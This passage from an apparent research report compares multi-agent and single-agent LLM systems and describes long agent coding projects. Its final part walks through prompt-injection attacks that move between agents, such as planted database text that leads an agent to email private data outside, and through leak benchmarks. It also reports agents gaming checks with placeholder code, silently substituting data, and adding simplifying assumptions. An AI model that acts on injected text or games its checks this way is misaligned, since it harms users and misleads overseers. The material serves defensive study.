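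The study also reports that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised team. Since their success rates were almost identical, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams therefore probably had more computation, at least in some of the tests. If so, their losses on PlanCraft and Terminal-Bench are stronger evidence against using teams there, and it is unclear how much of their gain on Finance-Agent came from dividing the work.

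#### How far the results reach

The statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

Kim and colleagues also used the model to choose a topology, and it picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases from the same benchmarks. It did worse with newer language models. It predicted that the hybrid team would win on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but a different team won each time.

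All the language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the teams had three working agents, while the products described above may start dozens or hundreds. In the study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues extrapolate to about 157 turns for a team of ten. That trend may not apply to systems such as Manus's Wide Research, whose subagents do not talk to each other.

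A smaller experiment is relevant to products such as Perplexity Computer, which combine models from several companies. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. A team in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 got just 17% right, although both were strong models at the time. Teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company did better when the strong model was used for the subagents, but only by two to five points on 100 questions. The experiment did not test Perplexity's approach of choosing a model to suit each subtask.

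### How teams fail

A score shows that a team failed but not why. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues addressed this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which sorts failures into 14 types, or modes. Kim and colleagues, who build on this taxonomy, describe its three broad groups:

- **Specification:** the task or an agent's role is badly defined. A vague task brief would belong here.
- **Misalignment between agents:** agents misunderstand each other or work at cross purposes. For example, one subagent might report prices in euros while another assumes dollars.
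- **Verification:** nobody checks the result properly, as when an orchestrator copies an invented ticket price into its answer.

Sorting failures in this way takes judgment, so it matters whether different coders reach the same verdict on the same run. Kim and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for the taxonomy. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

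Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%. This high agreement suggests that the categories are clear, but it does not show how common each failure is in current products or whether a single agent would have avoided it.

Kim and colleagues used four categories of their own to compare topologies. The rates for one agent are ranges.

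| Type of error | One agent | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% | – |
| Calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Forgetting information already established | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Failed coordination | – | 1.8% | 12.4% |

An orchestrator was associated with fewer ordinary errors and only a few new ones. The hybrid team, which had more complicated communication rules, had many more coordination failures. But the centralised team did not succeed more often overall, so fewer recorded errors did not reliably lead to more finished tasks.

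Teams and single agents also fail on different questions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, both as a single agent and as a team whose members took turns. Both solved the same 265 questions. The single agent solved another 124 that the team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed. The single agent had usually considered too few possibilities on those 72. The team had often strayed from the question on the other 124, and in 23 cases it found the correct answer and then dropped it. Choosing the correct answer whenever either one had it would have given 39% accuracy, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team.

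### Comparisons at equal budgets

In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions were multi-hop, meaning the answer to one part is needed to find the next, and the agents had to answer from text alone, without tools. The table shows the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions. The team that works on subtasks in parallel is most like the hierarchies in this report, because a planner divides the question and another component combines the answers.

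| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Team: steps in sequence | Team: subtasks in parallel | Team: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams lead only at a limit of 100 tokens, where the models hardly reason at all. From 500 tokens upward, a single agent has the highest average, though debate almost matches it. Agents do not always use the full limit. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better alone, with roughly 250 tokens of visible reasoning, than in the sequential team, which used about twice as many. The Gemini figures are approximate because Google's interface does not report thinking tokens exactly.

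#### Why one agent should win in theory

Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team passes on. The messages are made from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lowest possible error rate with C is no higher than with M, because an agent that has C could write the team's messages itself and then decide exactly as the team would.

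The proof depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent makes perfect use of its context. To test what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to one of the models. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the sequential team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

The other assumption is that C holds everything the team has seen. This is true when all the agents read the same question, but not when a research team's subagents read sixty company reports that would never fit in one context window. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to expect a team to reason better than one agent about a short text, but it doesn't settle whether a team can do better research.

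#### Other evidence at equal cost

*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from several studies, apparently including some of those above. In 474 comparisons from eight studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single agents with extra attempts or a matched budget. The gap was largest, at about 5 points, when the single agent could answer several times and, for instance, submit its most common answer. Teams scored higher in 24% of those comparisons. When the researchers matched thinking tokens or iterations, the gap was about 1 point.

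On a test of academic knowledge, however, debate and another method that combines several agents' answers beat repeated sampling by 1 to 3 points with similar amounts of computation. The average gap also depends on which studies are included. Leaving out one study, which supplied 180 comparisons, reduces the gap from 5 points to about 4.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of three roles, including a planner and an executor. The model's weights were frozen, but an automatic search tried to improve how both systems worked. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team used two to three times as much computation, the two tied at 73.9%.

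*SwarmBench*, by contrast, found that a swarm beat a single agent on three of four tasks, even when the single agent's budget matched the swarm's average cost. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single agent could reason, reflect and revise until the money ran out. The extra budget improved the single agent's results on most tasks.

The disagreement may come from how the single agent uses its budget. Revising one answer repeatedly may bring little, because the agent keeps building on its early mistakes and its context keeps growing. Several fresh attempts, or a cleared context as in Moonshot's test, might make better use of the same budget. The type of task matters too. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, whereas an orchestrator with real subtasks to hand out can use its budget to find new information.

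### A newer model at work in a terminal

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests newer models on tasks in business software, including ServiceNow, which handles internal requests, and ERPNext, which manages records such as orders and accounts. The agents work through a terminal. The study compares one agent with a planner and an executor that share the same model and tools.

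With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair of agents scored 6.8 percentage points higher than the single agent on ERPNext, where a task often involves several records that depend on one another. On ServiceNow, the single agent scored slightly higher, at 73.6%. A higher-scoring model averaged nearly the same either way, 78.7% alone and 78.8% as a pair, and the single agent cost less, at $1.22 per task.

The gain on ERPNext is surprising because dependent steps usually put a team at a disadvantage. But this pair did not split the work into parallel parts. The planner explored the system before the executor began, so it found information that an agent might overlook while exploring and acting at the same time. Planning first can therefore help even when dividing the work would not. The study concludes that a second agent mainly makes up for weaknesses in the model, which fits the lack of any real gain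 with the stronger model.

None of the comparisons in this section tests agents that operate a graphical interface by clicking and typing. A team might well struggle with such work, because it involves many steps that depend on each other, and every click changes what the agent sees next. That is so far only an inference from the Terminal-Bench and PlanCraft results.

### Which tasks gain

Whether a task's parts are independent seems to matter more than how hard the task is. In Kim and colleagues' study, one agent had similar success rates on Finance-Agent (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), but adding an orchestrator raised the rate on Finance-Agent by 81% and lowered it on Terminal-Bench by 19%. One way to check for independence is to ask whether someone could write all the task briefs before any subagent reports back. This is easy for collecting ticket prices from twenty museums, but not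 for finding a fault in a computer network, where the second brief depends on what the first subagent finds. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

Whether the material fits in one agent's context window also matters. *OrchBench* (2026) simulates teams that follow orchestration plans, without running the actual work, and varies the size of the context window. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a single agent had to compress its notes repeatedly, and teams led by 0.302 on the benchmark's measure of quality. With 128,000 tokens, the lead shrank to 0.007, and a single agent did better in 82% of the pairings of model and problem.

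The small average lead that remained for teams came from problems with 100 subtasks, where they were ahead by 0.362 and the single agent still had to compress its context 240 times on average. Teams were behind on problems with 50 subtasks or fewer. The number of subtasks at which teams start to do better will differ in a real product, but larger context windows should reduce the number of tasks that need a team.

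A team has more room to improve on a single agent when that agent's success rate is low, though improvement is not guaranteed. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% with its best team. The two models had the same rating on a general index of ability, so a developer would have to test a model on the task itself to see how much room there is.

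The gain also has to be worth its price. If a correct answer is worth V, a team pays off when

V × (p_team − p_one) > c_team − c_one

where p is the probability of success and c the cost. Suppose that one agent costs $1 per question and a team $3.75, in line with Anthropic's token figures. With Kimi K2.5's lead of 17.8 points over the plain agent on BrowseComp, the team pays off if a correct answer is worth more than about $15. Compared with the agent that discards old context, the lead is only 3.5 points, and the answer would have to be worth about $79. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because an agent that keeps working after clearing its context costs more than $1. A customer who needs the answer quickly may still prefer the team.

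## How much autonomy does the architecture add?

A hierarchy mainly lets agents work in parallel, and a remote machine lets them continue after the user disconnects. How long agents can go on without help seems to depend more on the model, and on whether the agents can reliably test their results, than on the architecture. In 2026 several developers described projects in which agents worked for days or weeks. People set the goal in all of these projects, and in most they also corrected the agents or changed the tests along the way.

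### Four parts of autonomy

People use the word "autonomy" for at least four different things:

- the time a system works without a person;
- the amount of work it does in parallel;
- the number of actions it takes for each human instruction;
- the decisions it makes itself, including whether to start more agents.

How long a system works alone, how much it decides, and how much it does in parallel can vary independently. A script that checks a ticket price every hour for a year works alone for a long time but decides almost nothing. Twenty subagents that look up museums for three minutes do a lot in parallel but work alone only briefly.

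| | Hierarchy | Remote machine | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without a person | Gives each part of the task a fresh context window | Keeps running when the user disconnects | Makes fewer mistakes that a person has to fix |
| Work in parallel | Divides the task and combines the results | Supplies computing power and separate workspaces | Follows its assignment and resolves conflicting edits |
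| Actions per instruction | Turns one request into many task briefs | Allows more kinds of action | Takes more useful steps before it goes off course |
| Decisions | May include how many agents to start | Include which programs to install | Gives people a reason to leave more decisions to the system |

Simple arithmetic connects time, parallel work and actions. If n agents each take r actions an hour for t hours, and a person gives m instructions in that time, the number of actions per instruction is:

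n · r · t / m

One agent that takes 60 actions an hour and works for two hours on a single instruction takes 120 actions. Ten such agents take 1,200, although the user is away for the same two hours. If the user has to answer five questions along the way, and each answer counts as an instruction, the average for the ten agents falls to 200 actions per instruction. This average does not measure progress, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search also raises it.

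### Four long projects

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of agents translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. The theorem determines when two mathematical descriptions of a chain of quantum particles represent the same states. An orchestrator assigned work to a proof writer, a scout that searched the existing library of proofs, a simplifier, and an agent that kept a readable summary of the mathematics consistent with the code. A separate automated reviewer checked proposed changes.

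*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a larger team of agents moved the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. He ran about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that start agents and pass work between them. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections.

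In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes using 16 agents of equal status to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. There was no orchestrator, and each agent worked in its own container and chose its own tasks.

Cursor built a web browser with a deeper hierarchy. Lin, the engineer behind the browser, writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

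| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Reported cost | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics theorem in Lean | Usually 3 to 5 subagents | Nearly 5 months | $20,206 | Lean checked the proofs; people reviewed the statements |
| Bun in Rust | Up to 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | Bun's existing tests, on six platforms |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Public test suites and real programs |
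| Cursor's browser | About 2,000 at the peak | About a week | Not given | Cursor published the code and a screenshot |

These costs cover the models but not the people's time. The cost given for the theorem covers a whole library of about 227,000 lines, roughly a quarter of which the theorem needed. It excludes the automated reviewers, which Lu and colleagues paid for separately.

Anthropic reports that similar work has since become more common at the company. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes individual developers moving ten code packages to new languages within a month. Each package had tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

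### How long the agents worked alone

A project can run for two weeks without any single agent working that long. Carlini's compiler took 16 agents two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if every agent ran day and night. When an agent finished, a simple loop started a new one in a fresh container, and the new agent read the progress files to learn the state of the project.

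The other projects relied on restarts too. Lu and colleagues kept about 450 files of notes on successful proofs, failed approaches and statements known to be false, so that later agents did not repeat mistakes. Lin writes that Cursor's system still needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal. Notes and restarts can also keep a single agent working, so the length of a project is weak evidence that a hierarchy adds autonomy.

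Sumner's agents ran on a server rented from Amazon, so they could work overnight without anyone keeping a laptop open. An office computer left on overnight would have served the same purpose. Between midnight and 5 a.m. on 6 May, the agents saved 944 sets of changes. The log does not record whether Sumner was watching.

The model seems to have made a larger difference than the architecture. Carlini tried the compiler project with successive Claude models. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled the Linux kernel. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task over long runs, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

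A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that each step has a probability e of causing an error that nobody repairs, and that errors are independent. The chance of completing N steps without such an error is:

(1 − e)^N

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, an agent completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If a better model lowers e to 0.1%, the figure rises to 90%. But if ten subagents running the better model take 100 steps each, and the result needs all ten parts, the team takes 1,000 steps and the chance that everything is right falls back to 37%. Adding subagents increases the number of steps without making any single step more reliable. To improve reliability, the system needs something that catches errors, such as a test or a reviewer.

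### Does parallel work need a hierarchy?

Before it introduced planners, Cursor tried agents of equal status. These agents chose tasks from a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler rule that rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of these problems.

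Carlini's agents also had equal status and used locks, yet they wrote a compiler that could build Linux. One likely reason is that his tests provided a list of tasks. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could pick a different one. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one very large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

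Carlini solved this without an orchestrator. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault probably lay in those files, so different agents could look for different faults. A planner may be most useful when no such test exists and someone has to work out what the separate tasks are.

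Parallel agents can also interfere with one another when they share a workspace. Two minutes after Sumner started his agents on all 1,448 files, they began to hide and discard one another's unsaved changes, because they shared copies of the code. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so he banned the commands responsible and settled on four copies with 16 agents each.

Later, some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that they put the whole server at risk. Instructions to the agents were not enough, so Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor use through the operating system. The server still crashed several times. Separate virtual machines would have avoided much of this trouble.

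### How often people stepped in

Sumner describes a project that needed close attention. Before any agent wrote code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He spent most of the 11 days checking the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the workflow instead of the code. For example, when he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within a few hours.

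Lu and colleagues intervened less often. They never wrote Lean code or chose a method of proof, but they reviewed the readable summary of the mathematics six times and found 10 to 30 problems each time. The problem that took the most work to fix was an assumption that the agents had added early on, which made the theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted every proof because each was formally correct. Once the supervisors pointed out the assumption, the agents had to reorganise many later arguments.

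The supervisors also had to supply sources. The agents first attempted the full theorem using a single review article, which left out too much of the proof. They succeeded only after the supervisors added the original papers. On another occasion, the agents wrote about 2,000 lines of code and a chapter about chains with no particles and other cases without physical meaning.

Lu and colleagues argue that longer proofs do not need more supervision, because Lean checks them. This is an advantage, but a supervisor still has to read every important definition and statement, so a project with more of them would need more supervision.

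Carlini put most of his work into the tests and the environment around the agents. Towards the end, new features tended to break things that already worked, so he built a stricter system of checks to prevent this.

None of these accounts gives the total hours that people worked or the number of instructions they gave, so we can't calculate actions per instruction, even for Bun, where the agents saved 6,502 sets of changes. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor's system ran continuously for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to the browser. That share doesn't show how much people directed the work, because a single human message can redirect hundreds of agents.

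### Which decisions the agents made

In the physics project, the supervisors chose the theorem's statement, and the agents decided how to prove it. For a simple version of the theorem, the agents found a proof based on a classical result in algebra that specialists do not normally use for this purpose. They chose this approach because Lean's library already contained most of the algebra they needed.

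Lu and colleagues also report that the orchestrator discovered its strategies without a hint from them. For example, it sent out independent tasks in parallel and had a cheap agent search the library before an expensive one attempted a proof. But their published system prompt tells the orchestrator to delegate independent steps simultaneously and always to search the library before delegating a proof. They may have added these instructions after seeing the orchestrator do both, but the published prompt still makes it hard to credit the orchestrator with the ideas.

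The agents had less influence over how the team was organised. Lu and colleagues added each new role when they noticed a bottleneck, though the agents had often reported it first. Sumner and Carlini fixed the number of agents themselves.

Cursor left more to its agents. A planner could start sub-planners for particular areas of the code, so agents decided how far to divide the work and how large the hierarchy became. Lin acknowledges that some agents ran for far too long. A developer can instead forbid subagents to start others, as Anthropic does in its hosted service. Hierarchical systems therefore differ in who decides how many agents to run.

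Directing the other agents also costs money. In the physics project, the orchestrator accounted for 43% of the recorded cost, more than the proof writer's 37%. The orchestrator ran far less often than the proof writer, but each run processed a much larger context.

### Good tests, incomplete tests and no tests

Bun was well suited to agents because it already had tests that did not depend on the programming language. On one version of Linux, these tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when all the tests passed, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

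Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which developers have since fixed. In one case, an agent filled in a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would replace it, but none did. As a result, Bun could handle only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. Two agents had reviewed the code, and it had passed the entire test suite.

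There is some outside evidence that the result works. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which suggests that Anthropic now ships the new version of Bun to its customers.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most test suites, but it does not replace an ordinary compiler. It relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on some processors, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations and often failed. He warns that with autonomous systems "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

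The browser had the weakest checks of the four. Willison noted that the published project at first had failing tests and no build instructions, though Cursor apparently fixed both soon afterwards. Cursor did not intend the browser for use outside the company, and Lin expected the code to have flaws.

In three of these projects, the agents also had an existing answer to work towards: the original Bun, other C compilers and published proofs. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and programming languages. Lattner was generally impressed, but he thinks this kind of work automates implementation, which makes design and judgment more important.

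*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions with no published answer. It gave them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

Two papers are a small sample, and an author may judge someone else's approach to their own question strictly. The result still shows that how long a system runs without a person is a poor measure of what it can do. These agents worked for about half as long as Sumner's, with less human help, and produced working code but did not really answer the question.

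### Why the architecture's share is unknown

All four projects combined a team of agents with new models, large budgets, carefully prepared tests and purpose-built harnesses. Nobody repeated a finished project with the same model, tools and budget but only one agent, so it is impossible to know how much the team contributed to the results.

Two partial comparisons suggest that the hierarchy helped. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a third-party summary of Cursor's work, reports that Cursor first tried to build the browser with a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it. The agents with equal status also failed. But Cursor was also improving its prompts and trying new models, and Lin believes that the prompts matter more than either the harness or the model. Cursor's emphasis was slightly different in Fortune (2026), which reports that today's models can stay coherent for much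 longer and that a custom layer keeps hundreds of agents in order.

Carlini instead kept the project the same and changed the model, and the results improved greatly. He does not say whether the tests and the harness also stayed the same, and he probably improved them as he learned.

A proper test would vary one thing at a time. It could compare one agent with a hierarchy, a local computer with a remote machine, and an older model with a newer one, which makes eight combinations. The effect of the hierarchy would then be

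Y(hierarchy, model, machine) − Y(one agent, model, machine)

where Y is the result, for instance the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes. The researchers would calculate this difference for each model and machine, because a hierarchy may help a strong model more than a weak one, or the reverse.

The single agent would need the same budget as the multi-agent system, and a harness that restarts it and keeps its notes. Without that harness, the test would partly measure what happens when a context window fills up, as Moonshot's comparison on BrowseComp did. People would also have to follow the same rules about when to help each system, and the researchers would have to count each intervention.

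Such an experiment would be expensive on this scale because runs differ by chance, so each combination needs several attempts. Five attempts at each would mean 40 runs, which would total about $6.6 million if each run cost as much as Bun, or $800,000 if each cost as much as the compiler. Smaller projects would be more practical, but they may not show problems that appear only after several days.

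### What task length says about a team

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, which can be very different from the time the model takes. METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks but only 20% of four-hour tasks.

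The time horizon therefore measures difficulty in human time. It does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, how many agents took part or what they cost. If twenty subagents each complete a separate one-hour task, they have done twenty hours of human work, but the time horizon is still one hour.

Researchers can apply the measure to a hierarchy by treating the whole team as one system. They would give the orchestrator a twenty-hour task and score only the final result. A team that divided such tasks well could have a longer horizon than a single agent running the same model, and the difference would be what the architecture adds. The team would have an advantage on tasks that split easily, so the result would depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

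The Bun rewrite shows that a single large project can be a misleading measure of task length. Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 working hours. That is roughly four hours for each of the 1,448 files. The agents did not need to be capable of a 6,000-hour task, because most of the work came in much smaller pieces, with the original code as a guide and an engineer watching for problems.

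## How do permissions and hostile instructions pass between agents?

A subagent gets its permissions from the wording of its task brief and from the tools and logged-in accounts that the harness gives it, and the two don't always match. Text from outside passes up the hierarchy in subagents' reports. If the orchestrator copies part of a report into its next brief, an agent with access to the user's accounts can receive a stranger's text as an instruction.

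### From the user's request to a logged-in account

Suppose a user wants to visit five museums in October. They ask the system to find the opening hours and enter the visits in their work calendar, and tell it not to invite colleagues or buy tickets. The orchestrator assigns one subagent to find the hours and another to make the calendar entries through the user's account.

The orchestrator can leave out the user's limits when it writes the briefs. If it tells the calendar subagent only to "add these five visits", the subagent can't know that it must not invite anyone. The omissions reported in *PerspectiveGap* suggest that this mistake is common.

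The subagent's account can give it more access than the user allowed, even if the brief is perfect. The user approved five new entries, but a calendar login usually also lets its holder read, change and delete every other appointment. The subagent has this extra access unless the harness or the calendar service restricts it.

A subagent can also change the task without telling the parent agent. In the museum example, if the October hours are not online yet, the subagent may return the September hours instead. The user could then end up with a visit on a day when the museum is closed, although no agent exceeded its permissions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests with data about industrial equipment, some subagents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a nearby machine or period. The parent agent sometimes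 used this data without noticing the substitution.

### Inherited permissions and permissions for one subtask

A harness can let subagents inherit the parent's permissions or grant each subagent only what its subtask needs. With inheritance, a subagent rarely gets stuck for lack of a tool. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines the risks of inheritance in three open-source agent frameworks, mainly OpenClaw. By default, an OpenClaw subagent gets every tool except those that manage sessions, so it can run shell commands, change files and browse the web. OpenClaw also gives it the parent's authentication profiles as a fallback.

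Cai and colleagues propose a stricter rule:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here ρ(b) is the role of subagent b, and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services that this role needs. For the subagent that looks up opening hours, the set might contain only a search engine and a browser. A hostile web page could still lead this subagent to write a false report, but the subagent could not edit the calendar itself.

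Subagents can inherit information as well as permissions. If OpenClaw copies the parent's whole context to a new subagent, it also copies any hostile instruction in that context. The copy doesn't update, so if the user later drops one museum from the list, or the orchestrator deletes a note that turns out to be malicious, the subagent keeps working from the old version.

To prevent this, Cai and colleagues suggest a shared log of withdrawn information that subagents check before they act. They also propose a registry that fixes each subagent's permissions at the start and checks every tool call against them. A parent could not grant a permission it does not have. But a subagent that discovers it needs another tool would have to return to the orchestrator.

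There is some evidence that limiting each agent's tools barely reduces performance. Ruan and colleagues claim that choosing tools for each subtask makes AOrchestra's subagents more accurate. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the effect more directly by dividing the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, among two to four specialised subagents under an orchestrator. Without attacks, five models completed an average of 71.7% of the tasks this way, compared with 71.0% when one agent had all the tools. The comparison did not cover account credentials, and the orchestrator could still reach every tool through its subagents.

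### How a sentence on a web page becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In a hierarchy, the agent that reads this text need not be the one that acts on it. Suppose one museum's website contains a sentence asking AI assistants to add the museum's anniversary party to visitors' calendars:

1. The research subagent reads the page. It cannot open the calendar, but it writes in its report that visitors should add the party.
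2. The orchestrator treats the report as finished work by its own subagent. It tells the calendar subagent to add the five visits and the party.
3. The calendar subagent follows the orchestrator's instruction and makes six entries.

The user didn't ask for the party, and the calendar subagent never saw the web page. An extra calendar entry does little harm, but a request to forward a private document could reach a subagent the same way.

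Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and they show that it can happen even when each agent is strongly protected individually. They used CaMeL, a 2025 defence that splits an agent into two models. The planning model sees only the user's instruction and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call. The other model processes outside data but has no tools. Hostile text can therefore change the program's data but can't add a new action.

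In their demonstration, the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database, and another handled messages. The researchers had planted text in the database asking for a copy to be sent to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole text as a request from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to Slack and also emailed it to the outside address.

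The researchers also prove that whenever agents can freely use what they read when writing instructions for one another, a single source of untrusted text is enough for outsiders to influence another agent's plan. Protecting each agent separately cannot rule this out.

### Does dividing the work make the system safer?

The argument for separation is that the agent that reads the web doesn't need credentials, so an attacker has to get an instruction past at least one more model before it can do damage. The argument against it is that every added agent is another model exposed to hostile text, and every report is another way for hostile instructions to spread. A report may also look more trustworthy than the web page it is based on.

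*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a simulated company database with a public and a private table. Only privileged users could access the private table, so an attacker could not get the data by asking for it. The attack instead used hostile text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, the database agent could read that text and then use the user's permission to fetch the private data. The access control worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the user's request from instructions in the text.

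In the main test, the attack succeeded only if the private data reached an outside email address. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data. In another version, the attack tried to copy the private data into the public table. The researchers ran this version with the database agent alone and with an orchestrator between it and the user. The results table shows the average number of questions per successful attack for three database sizes. A lower number means a more vulnerable system.

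| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, no success | 225, 500, 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 78, 450, 500 |

Adding the orchestrator made attacks succeed more often against both GPT-4.1 models and somewhat less often against Gemini. The highest figures probably reflect one or two successful attacks each. An orchestrator is therefore not a reliable defence, and a model's safety as a single agent is a poor guide to its safety in a team.

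A subagent can hide the warning signs of an attack from the orchestrator. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the subagents and Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator, the email attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the hostile text, so the version that reached Claude lacked the features that made the original suspicious. With the roles reversed, the attack succeeded at most once in 84 questions. Some designs save money by using weaker models as subagents, but these are often the agents that read outside text first.

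Separation can also reduce leaks in final answers while adding leaks in the messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Private information that the task did not require appeared in 43.2% of final answers with one agent and 27.2% with two. But it appeared in the two agents' messages to each other in 68.8% of runs, and in 41.7% of runs it appeared in internal channels but not in the final answer.

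These internal "leaks" include needless sharing between agents of the same system, even if no outsider ever saw the data. A single agent has no internal messages to leak through. The figures measure how much private data an attacker could find in the messages, not how often anyone would steal it. Checking only the final answer is not enough to prevent internal leaks. In tests without an attacker, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%.

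### Trust in a subagent's label

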